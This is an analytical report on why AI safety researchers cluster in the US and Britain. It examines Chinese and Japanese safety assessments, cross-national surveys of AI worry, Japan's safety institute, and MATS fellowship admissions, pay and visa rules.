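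A Chinese assessment was also fairly critical. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated research body, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the academy rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. Because *anquan*, the Chinese word for safety, also means security, these ratings may cover different problems from those in the American index.

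Neither assessment counts jobs, but reviewers for the American one found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, an American company that pays very well for capability work. xAI also scored below two of the three Chinese companies, so a weak commitment to safety is not unique to China.

### Whether safety posts are scarcer outside the hubs

Capability work pays more than safety work in the United States and Britain too, so pay can explain why China has fewer members in the network only if Chinese researchers have fewer paid safety posts. Nobody seems to have counted advertised safety vacancies by country. The nearest substitute is the 2025 staff list, which the table compares with the number of AI papers from each country between 2019 and 2024.

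| Country | Listed safety staff | AI papers | Staff per 10,000 AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 289 | 77,219 | 37 |
| United States | 542 | 261,681 | 21 |
| Canada | 10 | 44,181 | 2 |
| China | 45 | 459,932 | 1 |
| India | 0 | 186,797 | 0 |
| Japan | 0 | 57,389 | 0 |

At the American rate, China would have about 950 safety staff. The list misses many Chinese groups, but it would have to miss about 20 of every 21 safety staff there to account for the whole gap. Paid posts that the network would recognise are almost certainly scarcer in China, as the incentive explanation requires. Canada's low rate suggests that such posts can be scarce in an English-speaking country too, though the list probably misses safety researchers at Canadian universities, as it does elsewhere.

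Filled posts are an imperfect measure of opportunity, because a laboratory in Hangzhou may have tried to hire and found nobody. Vacancies would be a better measure, especially if we knew how long each stayed open and how many people applied. They would help show whether a country has too few interested researchers, leaving many posts unfilled, or too few jobs for the many people who apply.

France is a useful comparison with China because it has strong AI companies but none of China's restrictions on foreign donors. At the American rate, France would have about 84 safety staff, but the list has only two small French organisations, and French students have struggled to find even a safety internship at home. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, and the reviewers wrote that its leaders consistently play down the risks of the most advanced AI. It is unclear how many safety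 posts Meta and Google DeepMind offer at their French offices.

French graduates who want to work on safety therefore face much the same choice as Chinese ones, between well-paid capability jobs nearby and safety jobs that are mostly abroad. Chinese politics and a Chinese dislike of altruism are therefore probably not the only causes of the shortage of safety posts. Capability pay attracts researchers in California too, but California has many employers, so a researcher there who finds no safety team at xAI can apply to several other organisations without moving.

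In this form, the incentive explanation overlaps heavily with the grants explanation, because donors fund many of the safety jobs in the hubs. Companies and governments fund others, and ByteDance's department suggests that a country could gain safety jobs without philanthropy.

ByteDance's recruitment is also a small test of Lao Mein's claim. If the ten posts match Top Seed pay and still attract few strong applicants, money was not the main obstacle. If many capability researchers apply, his coworkers were probably telling the truth about what would make them move. The company is filling the posts in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, and any researcher it hires in San Jose will count as American by residence.

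## Japan: whether culture shapes how AI risk is seen

Japan has none of China's restrictions on foreign donors or public debate, and it can afford to pay safety researchers. Yet the 2025 count of the network's staff includes no organisation clearly based there, and Japanese researchers publish safety papers at about half the average rate. A common explanation is that Japanese people see machines differently.

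The strong version of the cultural explanation is that people in some cultures see machines as companions and do not expect them to turn on humans. On this view, Japanese children grow up with Astro Boy, the kind-hearted robot hero Osamu Tezuka created in the early 1950s, while American children grow up with Frankenstein's monster and the Terminator. Some writers also cite Shinto, a Japanese religion in which objects as well as living things can have spirits. The argument is that Japanese children who become AI researchers will therefore see warnings about extinction as a foreign kind of story and work on something else.

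The idea that Japanese culture is more accepting of AI has some support. In 2017 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the country's main association of AI researchers, adopted ethical guidelines for its members. Under the last article, AI must also follow the guidelines to become a member of society, or something close to one. An American professional body seems unlikely to adopt such a rule. But the rule also implies that AI could misbehave, and not all Japanese stories portray machines as friendly. In *Ghost in the Shell*, a manga that began in 1989, a government program becomes conscious and escapes its makers.

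The weak version is that publics differ in how much they worry about AI, whether or not tradition is the reason, and that countries where people worry little produce few safety researchers.

### How worried people say they are

Several recent surveys asked people in Japan, the United States and Britain the same questions. *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), by the opinion research firm GlobeScan, draws on an online survey of 31,960 people in 33 markets in July and August 2025. Respondents rated "the dangers of artificial intelligence" as a very serious, somewhat serious, not very serious or not at all serious global problem. GlobeScan published the answers of Generation Z, the youngest adults.

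*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) surveys the general adult population but does not include China. The Pew Research Center interviewed 28,333 people in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans that June. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

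Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with just over 1,000 in most countries. They asked each person to compare the benefits and risks of AI, either in general or in one use such as healthcare. The table shows the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks, next to the measures of worry from the other two surveys.

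| Country | Gen Z calling AI's dangers "very serious" | Adults more concerned than excited | Adults saying benefits outweigh risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 50% | 35% |
| United Kingdom | 30% | 39% | 37% |
| Japan | 12% | 28% | 41% |
| China | 13% | – | 69% |
| Germany | 24% | 29% | 37% |
| Netherlands | 16% | 34% | 31% |
| Italy | 13% | 50% | 41% |
| India | 40% | 19% | 55% |

Japanese people seem less worried than Americans and Britons. The gap is wide in the first two columns but small in the third, where chance alone could produce the four-point difference between Japan and Britain with about 1,000 respondents per country. China is much further from the English-speaking countries in the third column than Japan is.

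In the Pew survey, Germans and Japanese gave nearly the same answers. In Germany 29% were mainly concerned, 17% mainly excited, and 53% equally concerned and excited. The figures for Japan were 28%, 16% and 55%. If a tradition of friendly robots explains the Japanese answers, the German ones must have a different explanation.

The rankings also change from one survey to another. Italian adults were as concerned as American ones, but young Italians were among the least likely to call the dangers very serious. Young Indians tied for the most likely to do so, while Indian adults were among the least concerned. Some of these differences may reflect who was surveyed. Pew interviewed Indians face to face, and only 14% of them had heard or read a lot about AI, while GlobeScan reached young people who were already online. Even so, the surveys do not support the idea that each nation has a fixed attitude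 to AI.

Levels of worry also poorly predict where the network has members. Young Indians are as worried as young Americans, but the staff list has no organisation clearly based in India. Young Dutch people are about half as likely as young Britons to call the dangers very serious, though the Netherlands has more effective altruists per head than Britain. Young people in China express very little worry, but Chinese researchers write more safety papers than those of any country except the United States.

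The best evidence for the weak version is *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, by the polling company Ipsos, which draws on its 2026 survey of 32 countries. It groups the United States with Canada, Australia and Britain as more nervous and less excited about AI than other countries. Two of these four countries contain the network's main hubs. However, the Americans in the survey were pessimistic about disinformation, jobs and the economy, which are not the network's main concerns. The network could also have influenced public opinion, since English-language newspapers have carried its warnings for years. And Yudkowsky and Bostrom founded their institutes long before most people had an opinion about AI.

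None of the questions in the table mentions loss of control or extinction. Someone who fears losing their job to a chatbot and someone who expects AI to kill everyone would both call the dangers very serious.

### How people use a rating scale

Gillespie and colleagues also found that about 70% of Japanese respondents were worried about AI, compared with 64% across the advanced economies and 43% in China. Yet among GlobeScan's young respondents, Japan and China were nearly level. The results probably differ partly because the surveys covered different age groups and partly because people in different countries use rating scales differently.

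In 1995, Chen, Lee and Stevenson compared how secondary-school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States answered questions on a scale. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans did, and the US students chose the extremes most often.

Suppose people in two countries feel the same range of worry, and a pollster asks 100 in each to pick one of five answers from "not at all" to "extremely". In the first country, 20 people choose each answer. In the second, people avoid the ends of the scale, so the counts are 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10. If the pollster counts only the top answer, the second country looks half as worried as the first (10% against 20%). If the pollster counts everyone who chose the middle answer or higher, it looks more worried (70% against 60%).

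GlobeScan counted only people who chose the top answer on a four-point scale, while Gillespie and colleagues counted everyone from the middle of a five-point scale upwards. A Japanese preference for moderate answers would therefore lower Japan's figure in the first survey and raise it in the second, which matches the results. It would also help explain why 55% of Japanese respondents told Pew they were equally concerned and excited, more than in any other country except South Korea (61%). But many of them may sincerely feel both, and a single question cannot distinguish mixed feelings from a habit of giving moderate answers.

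People also differ in how readily they agree with statements. Someone who seldom agrees with any statement will seem neither excited about AI nor afraid of it. Questions that make respondents weigh hopes against fears, such as those in the last two columns of the table, reduce this problem.

Translation and the way pollsters reach people can also distort comparisons. Gillespie and colleagues had one translator translate the questions into each language and another translate them back into English. This catches changes of meaning, but it doesn't show whether the word for "worried" sounds stronger in Japanese than in English. Pew telephoned people in Japan and Britain but reached most Americans online, where no interviewer hears the answer. Pollsters could measure how differently people use the rating scale by asking everyone to rate the worry of the same imaginary person before rating their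 own.

China's low level of worry does not seem to come from how respondents use the answer scale, because it appears whichever answers are counted. Japan's position depends heavily on the question asked. *AI Pessimism in Japan*, an article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, describes the country as unusually pessimistic about AI. It reports that Japanese respondents have little confidence that AI will improve their lives or society, while Chinese respondents are much more hopeful.

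The speed at which Japanese opinion of AI has changed is also hard to reconcile with a culture that sees machines as companions. Gillespie and colleagues found that the share of Japanese people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 43% in 2022 to 21% in 2024, one of the two largest falls among the 17 countries they surveyed in both years. People's experience of chatbots could have changed that much in two years, but a tradition going back to Shinto could hardly have done so.

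### Experiments on attitudes to robots

Researchers tested the stereotype of the robot-loving Japanese long before chatbots became common. In 2007 Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues published answers from 467 people in seven countries to a 14-item questionnaire on negative attitudes towards interacting with robots, their influence on society and their emotions. They recruited about half the participants at universities and the rest through online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog.

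The Americans had the most positive attitudes toward robots and the Mexicans the most negative. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. The study is weak evidence about whole nations because it averaged fewer than 70 people per country, many of them robot enthusiasts. But if Japanese culture made people fond of robots, the effect should probably have been visible even in this sample.

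People may also give answers they think sound reasonable. In 2009, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho tried to avoid this problem by using an implicit association test to compare staff at a Japanese and an American university. Participants in such a test use two keys to sort words or pictures into categories as quickly as they can. If they sort faster when "robot" and "weapon" share a key, they probably associate the two.

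The Japanese academics had much more experience of robots than the Americans, but both groups associated pleasant things more with humans than with robots, and weapons more with robots than with humans. The researchers concluded that factors other than attitudes, such as economic structure or government policy, better explained why Japan uses so many robots. This study is more relevant than a national poll because university staff are closer to AI researchers than the general public is.

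Other results fit the stereotype better. When Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn compared people in Japan and Britain in 2015, the British were more negative about humanoid robots. Together, the experiments suggest a modest difference that depends on the type of robot and the comparison country. They also concern machines with bodies, and someone can like a robot dog and still worry about software that deceives its developers.

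### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers' opinions matter more here than the public's, because nearly all technical safety staff come from this group. The best-known regional comparison is in a survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, which received 352 replies from authors at two leading machine-learning conferences held in 2015. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and grouped respondents by the region where they had been undergraduates. This reflects origin more closely than residence, so a graduate of a Chinese university working in California counted as Asian.

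Respondents from Asia gave a median of 30 years until advanced AI was as likely as not to exist, compared with 74 years for those from North America. The Asian researchers therefore did not dismiss advanced AI as distant, and if anything they had more reason to take its risks seriously. But people can expect powerful machines soon without fearing them. China also supplied more of the respondents than any country except the United States, so the Asian median is weak evidence about Japan.

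Researchers also differ in how well they know the arguments about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Many were highly skilled in machine learning but had encountered few of the basic ideas in AI safety. People who are already concerned probably read more about safety, so the link does not prove that reading changes minds. If it does, a researcher in Tokyo might be unconcerned because nobody near her discusses the subject, and she might react to the arguments much like a colleague in Toronto who was also new to them.

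The public is less worried about AI in Japan and China than in the United States. Among AI researchers, however, the regional difference is in when they expect powerful AI to arrive, and those more familiar with the arguments about risk tend to be more concerned. Settling whether culture matters would require comparing how worried Japanese AI researchers are about severe risks with how worried equally well-informed researchers are elsewhere. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison with enough Japanese respondents to draw a conclusion.

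### Safety organisations in Japan

AI safety organisations appeared quickly in Japan once the subject became prominent worldwide. In March 2023 Araya, a Japanese AI company, and Conjecture, a London safety company, held the country's first conference on AI alignment in Tokyo. Later that year, Japanese researchers set up the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a non-profit that promotes alignment research. Tokyo hosted a technical AI safety conference in April 2024.

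Japan's government moved at about the same speed as those of Britain and the United States. As chair of the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023, Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced a safety institute that December, and the Japan AI Safety Institute opened on 14 February 2024, three months after Britain and the United States announced theirs. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and its first director, Akiko Murakami, came from an insurance company. In September 2024 the institute published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming them.

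The German and Japanese publics answered Pew's question about AI almost identically, but Germany still had no AI safety institute in 2025. A difference in public attitudes therefore cannot explain why Japan was faster. Diplomacy is a more likely explanation, because Japan chaired the G7's talks on AI and so had an obvious reason to set up its own institute.

The institute is weak evidence about what Japanese researchers believe, because governments can open a safety office to gain a place in international discussions, as China's association shows. The institute is also part of an agency that promotes information technology, so it will spend much of its time on reliability and security. Its existence does show that Japanese officials found AI safety respectable enough to support publicly, which would be surprising if the culture made AI risk sound absurd.

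The staff list used for the main count of the network dates from September 2025, a year and a half after the institute opened, yet it appears to include neither the institute nor ALIGN. Japan's count of zero is therefore partly due to this omission, though the total would still be small if the list included them.

If the number of safety researchers in Japan rose quickly once institutions and money appeared, that would be strong evidence against culture as the main barrier. The evidence so far is incomplete. Organisations formed quickly, and safety's share of Japanese AI papers roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024, as it did in China. But most of the safety papers are about safety in the broad sense, and nobody seems to have counted the people in Japan who work on severe risks.

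Private funders have given little money to AI safety work in Japan. None of the 48 Coefficient Giving grants in the samples from 2024 and 2025 went to a recipient clearly based there. The shortage of local employers, the effort of working in English and the small EA community could explain most of Japan's absence even if culture had no effect. A funder could separate the effect of culture from that of money by advertising similar safety posts in Tokyo and Munich, at the same pay relative to local AI jobs, and comparing the number of qualified applicants.

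### From national averages to individual researchers

Even a reliable survey of the Japanese public would be weak evidence of why a particular researcher stays out of AI safety. Inferring the traits of individuals from the average of their group is known as the ecological fallacy. That inference is especially risky here because the network is so small. Japan has more than ten million people in Generation Z, so even if only 12% of them consider the dangers of AI very serious, that is over a million people, about a thousand times the number of full-time safety staff in the world.

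Differences within countries can also be larger than those between them. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that 59% of older Greeks but only 18% of younger ones were more concerned than excited. That 41-point gap is nearly twice the gap between the United States and Japan. In Britain, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned.

AI researchers are not typical of their countries on these measures. In many of the countries, people who were young, well educated or constantly online were less concerned about AI, and those who had heard a lot about it were often more excited. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot were mainly excited, against 19% of those who had heard a little. Researchers have usually heard more about AI than other people and chose it as a career, so they are probably more excited and less concerned than the general public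 in South Korea, the United States and Japan.

Culture could still matter through the people around a researcher. A professor who finds extinction a ridiculous topic can turn down a doctoral proposal on it, and parents may advise against a job they cannot explain to relatives. The opinions of a few thousand professors and managers matter more here than the national average. A study could ask supervisors in Japanese, German and American computer science departments whether they would accept a student who wanted to work on loss of control, and why. Culture would be a more likely explanation if Japanese supervisors refused more often because the idea seemed foolish, and a less likely one if they refused for lack of funding or a qualified examiner.

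## The MATS fellowship: recruits from abroad and hubs in Berkeley and London

A graduate in Osaka whose professor won't supervise a thesis on loss of control over AI can still apply to a fellowship abroad. The best known is MATS, now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, which pays people to work on a research project with an experienced mentor in Berkeley or London for about three months. Because MATS accepts applicants of any nationality, its intake could help show whether the researchers missing from Japan, India and Germany have moved to the hubs.

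### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives admission figures for the cohort that began in summer 2026, the latest with published figures.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Went on to apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
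| Ranked by at least one group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model did the first screening and graded the applications that passed. On the largest track, for experimental work, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. Suppose two applicants earn 8 out of 10 on everything, but one has directly relevant experience and the other has distant experience. Their totals would be 8.0 and 6.4. Relevant experience is sensible to reward, but it is harder to get in a country with no safety groups.

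Contacts may help too. In an analysis of five cohorts, MATS (2026) found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other type. An equally able applicant in Lima is less likely to know someone who can give one. In the same analysis, these references were only modestly related to mentors' later ratings of fellows, and mostly overlapped with other information in the application. Application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort, so MATS probably rejects many people who would have done well.

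MATS may also disqualify applicants who use language models to write any part of an application, unless a form explicitly allows it, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. The ban makes applications easier to compare, but it takes away tools that have made writing in English easier for non-native speakers.

The first form takes one or two hours, but the whole process can take much longer. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), who did not receive an offer from MATS, recorded spending 22 hours on its application process: 4 on the general application, 13 on applications to individual mentors, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test.

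The next MATS cohort runs for 12 weeks from 19 January 2027. Fellows receive a stipend of $1,600 a week ($19,200 in total), travel, housing, an office and weekday meals. They can also apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of recent applicants for an extension have received one.

Most fellows seem to stay in the field. According to MATS (2026), 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded active safety start-ups. The survey was voluntary, and MATS's own analysts warn that it over-represents successful alumni. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* also put the share working in safety at about 80%, based on 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS. He estimated that another 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Clay judged by eye who worked in safety, and people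 who had left the field may have been less likely to list a fellowship.

### What "roughly 50% international" leaves open

In its call for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS stated that "roughly 50% of fellows are international" but did not define "international". If it means "not American", the figure includes any fellows from English-speaking cities such as Manchester and Toronto.

A cohort has about 120 fellows, so about 60 would be international. How many of them come from non-Anglophone countries depends on the mix:

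- If international fellows were distributed like the network's listed staff outside the United States, about 66% would be British or Canadian. About 21 fellows would then be non-Anglophone, or 17% of the cohort.
- If they were distributed like the respondents to the 2024 EA survey who lived outside the United States, about 21% would be British. At most 48 fellows would be non-Anglophone, or 40% of the cohort, and fewer once Canadians and Australians were subtracted.

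Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right, but 17% and 40% are both consistent with MATS's statement. The true figure could also be higher than 50%, because a fellow who grew up in Shanghai and now has an American passport might not count as international.

MATS does not seem to have published a breakdown by country. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026) compares applicants by gender and race only, and many of the racial groups are too small to compare reliably. Country figures for one cohort would have the same problem, because a country with few applicants could easily receive no offers by chance. But MATS could combine cohorts to get larger samples. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) counts 7,022 completed applications over the last five cohorts, including repeat applications.

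Similar programmes don't give much more detail. For the summer 2026 course at ARENA, a London training programme, 571 people applied and 26 completed it. ARENA (2026) reports that they came from the United Kingdom, the European Union, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina, but not how many came from each. India and Argentina have few or no listed safety employers, so at least a few people from such countries do complete the course.

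### Why people have to move

The six usual explanations leave out the fact that jobs, mentors and events are concentrated in a few cities. Most people from elsewhere have to move to join the network, and whether they can depends on visas, money and family. A country could have many researchers who are interested in AI safety and speak good English, yet few network members, because those who succeed move away.

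This explanation overlaps with the one about grants, since donors pay for much of what exists in the hubs. But the two suggest different remedies. If a graduate in Lima can't move abroad, a grant for one post in Lima would help her more than a grant for ten in Berkeley. The hub explanation also implies that the gap between countries should be smaller when researchers are counted by origin than by residence.

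People who have been to the hubs think being there matters. ARENA's participants rated the value of working at LISA, the shared London workplace for safety researchers, at 9.4 out of 10, and often said they learned most about the field over lunch and dinner. Two of them entered hiring processes as a direct result of being there. One former MATS fellow, quoted in an earlier MATS analysis, said they knew more people and heard of more opportunities because of the programme. All of these people were able to attend, and nobody asked similar applicants who had stayed at home.

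Governance work can be tied even more closely to a place. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, notes that people working on American policy usually need to spend a lot of time in Washington, and those working on European policy in Brussels. Some public posts also require citizenship or a security clearance, so a Brazilian fellow who moved to Washington could still be ineligible for them.

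Remote work partly removes the need to move to a hub. MATS allows it case by case, depending mainly on the mentor, and fellows can do the extension remotely if their mentor agrees. Some people also use remote programmes to reach the hubs. Clay found 13 people who had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, a remote programme, more than between MATS and any other technical fellowship.

MATS could test how much location matters by comparing the later careers of remote fellows with those of fellows in Berkeley. But mentors probably allow remote work mostly for people they already trust, so the two groups may differ in more than location.

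Competition makes any disadvantage matter more. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number of full-time-equivalent staff in the whole field on the 2025 list. Some people do several fellowships and the staff list is incomplete, but there are almost certainly many more fellows than openings. An employer in London that can choose among dozens of candidates already in the city has little reason to wait months for someone who needs a visa.

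### Who can get a visa

Fellowships have very different visa rules. The table shows the terms that four of them offered in their latest available calls.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Help with visas |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | $1,600 a week | J-1 visa for Berkeley, none for London |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | None |
| GovAI Summer Fellowship | 3 months | £12,000 in total | Sponsors temporary work visas for London |
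| ARENA | 4–5 weeks | None, but covers travel and housing | Assistance with coming to London |

Anthropic's fellowship has the most restrictive terms for applicants from abroad. Fellows must have the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, all English-speaking countries, and must live in that country during the programme. A German citizen living in Munich without such a right can't take part, even remotely. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that 25% to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer from the company.

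GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* shows that a London programme can sponsor visas for short stays. MATS sponsors visas only for the United States, through the J-1, a visa for exchange visitors such as researchers and trainees. It says that people who have trouble getting a J-1 can probably work from its London office, but it offers no visa support there, so this mainly helps people who can already come to Britain. ARENA (2025) offers visa assistance but no stipend, so participants need savings or an employer willing to give them a month's leave.

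The United States tightened its rules for J-1 visitors in 2026. Previously, they could stay for as long as they followed the terms of their programme, and the programme's sponsor could handle many extensions. National Law Review's *DHS Final Rule Ends 'Duration of Status'* (2026) describes a rule, due to take effect on 15 September, that replaces this with a fixed period and makes many visitors apply to the immigration service for more time. The initial period can last up to four years, according to EIN Presswire's *DHS final rule eliminates 'duration of status' policy for certain visa holders* (2026).

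Four years is much longer than any fellowship, so the rule would mainly affect extensions at MATS. A fellow admitted for 12 weeks might learn near the end that her fellowship had been extended by a year. If she applied for more time before her stay expired, she could keep working for up to 240 days while the immigration service considered her application. That would cover a six-month extension but not a twelve-month one. MATS may avoid the problem by arranging a longer stay from the start, and it is too early to know how the rule works in practice.

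The State Department has also proposed changes to the J-1 programme. Chadha reports in *US plans biggest overhaul of J-1 visa rules in over 25 years* that sponsors would have 30 days to correct minor errors in a visitor's record, down from 120. They would also have to request extensions beyond the maximum stay for the visitor's category at least three months ahead, though this may not affect many fellows.

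An earlier change made it easier for some J-1 visitors to stay in the United States. Some J-1 visitors must go home for two years before they can get certain other American visas, and this can apply to people with skills that their home country is thought to need, including computer science. In December 2024 the State Department cut the number of countries on its skills list from 82 to 45. The countries removed include India, China, Brazil and South Korea, according to Business Standard's *US eases immigration routes for J-1 visa holders from India, China*. Visitors from the removed countries no longer have to go home because of the list, even if they arrived before the change, though government funding can still bring them under the two-year rule.

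The rule still affects many visitors from poorer countries. The department now presumes that countries with a GDP per head below $7,500 benefit when their skilled people return, according to Mondaq's *Understanding The New Exchange Visitor Skills List Update* (2024). A MATS fellow from one of the 45 listed countries might receive an offer in Berkeley and then have to wait two years or seek a waiver. If the rule used to keep researchers out of the American network, more Indian and Chinese fellows should have stayed on after December 2024 than before, while the number staying from countries still on the list should have changed less.

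Nobody seems to have published how many people a fellowship has lost to visa problems. ARENA selected 35 people for its 2026 course, but 8 could not attend because of "a mixture of personal circumstances". It does not say whether these included visa problems, and elsewhere it gives the number of offers as 30. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a guide for programme staff, puts applicants who can't get a visa, are in the wrong place or lack money in a separate group, because their difficulty has nothing to do with talent. Programmes that record such cases could publish the totals.

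### A Russian-speaking entrant's account

In 2026, a newcomer whose first language is Russian described how these obstacles combine. The writer had spent fifteen years as an editor in Russian-language media before trying to enter AI safety, and had been in the United States for a few years.

In this account, credentials are the least serious barrier. Employers may discount a foreign degree or career, but an applicant can make up for it by publishing a good project, such as a small test of how AI systems behave. The account treats access to the network as the hardest barrier because individuals can do least about it. People near the hubs hear informally which organisations are credible, who needs help with a project and whom to contact. People who watch a conference online get the talks but miss the corridor conversations that lead to jobs.

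Mid-career entrants also have rent to pay and often children to support. They have to study and build a portfolio while working, and many can't afford an unpaid fellowship or a temporary move. Their professional habits may also count against them. The writer thinks people in AI safety expect authors to state their uncertainty and spell out their assumptions, and may mistake another tradition's way of arguing for poor reasoning.

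The writer's main claim is that these barriers interlock, so removing one may not help. Suppose 800 able people want to enter the field, and each needs a visa, enough money and a useful contact. If half of them have each of these, independently of the others, about 100 have all three. Giving everyone a visa raises that number to 200, while giving everyone all three raises it to 800. A funder who tried only visas might wrongly conclude that visas hardly matter, because the other 600 people would still lack money, a contact or both. In practice the barriers are probably not independent, since people with money find it easier to travel and meet people.

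This is one person's testimony, as the writer acknowledges, and it mainly concerns people in mid-career. The finding about references at MATS gives some support to the claim about contacts, as does *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which suggests that non-researchers are most likely to get a first job through personal connections. The writer, who now counts as American by residence, still faced the other barriers after moving to the United States, so living closer to the hubs was not enough on its own.

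### Counting researchers by origin

AI research in general depends heavily on migration. *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, an older survey report, found that half of the American AI workforce and two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programmes were born abroad. MATS seems about as international as the workforce and less so than the graduate programmes. The comparison is rough, because a researcher born abroad may since have become an American citizen, and MATS may draw on quite different countries.

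Migration on this scale could hide much of the non-Anglophone presence in the safety network. About 14% of the listed staff work in continental Europe or China, judging by the location of their main office, and another 9% are hard to place. Nobody knows how many of the staff in American and British offices grew up elsewhere, but two estimates give a rough range. Both assume that 34.1% of staff in Britain are immigrants, the same proportion as among EA respondents there.

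| Assumed share of immigrants among American staff | Immigrant staff in the US and UK | Staff with non-Anglophone origins, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4%, as among EA respondents in the US | 166 | 30% |
| 50%, as in the American AI workforce | 370 | 48% |

The last column adds the immigrant staff to the 157 in continental Europe and China, and divides by all 1,093 on the list. It counts every immigrant as coming from a non-English-speaking country, although a Canadian in Berkeley or an Australian in London does not. It also leaves out the staff who are hard to place, some of whom may come from such countries. Even so, the share by origin could be twice the share by residence, or more.

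If the gap is smaller when researchers are counted by country of origin instead of where they work, that would suggest the shortage in countries like India has local causes, such as a lack of jobs. If Indian researchers are also rare in Berkeley, despite the many Indian engineers in the United States, something must put them off or keep them out before they reach the hubs. Effective altruism's small presence in India would then be a more plausible explanation.

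MATS may already hold most of the data needed to answer this question. It arranges J-1 visas, so it must know the citizenship of the fellows who use them, and it has years of applications with scores at each stage. It could publish the number of applicants, offers and fellows by citizenship, by country of first degree and by country of residence at the time of application. It could also compare people with similar scores who did and did not need a visa, to see whether visas affect who takes up a place and who still works on safety two years later.
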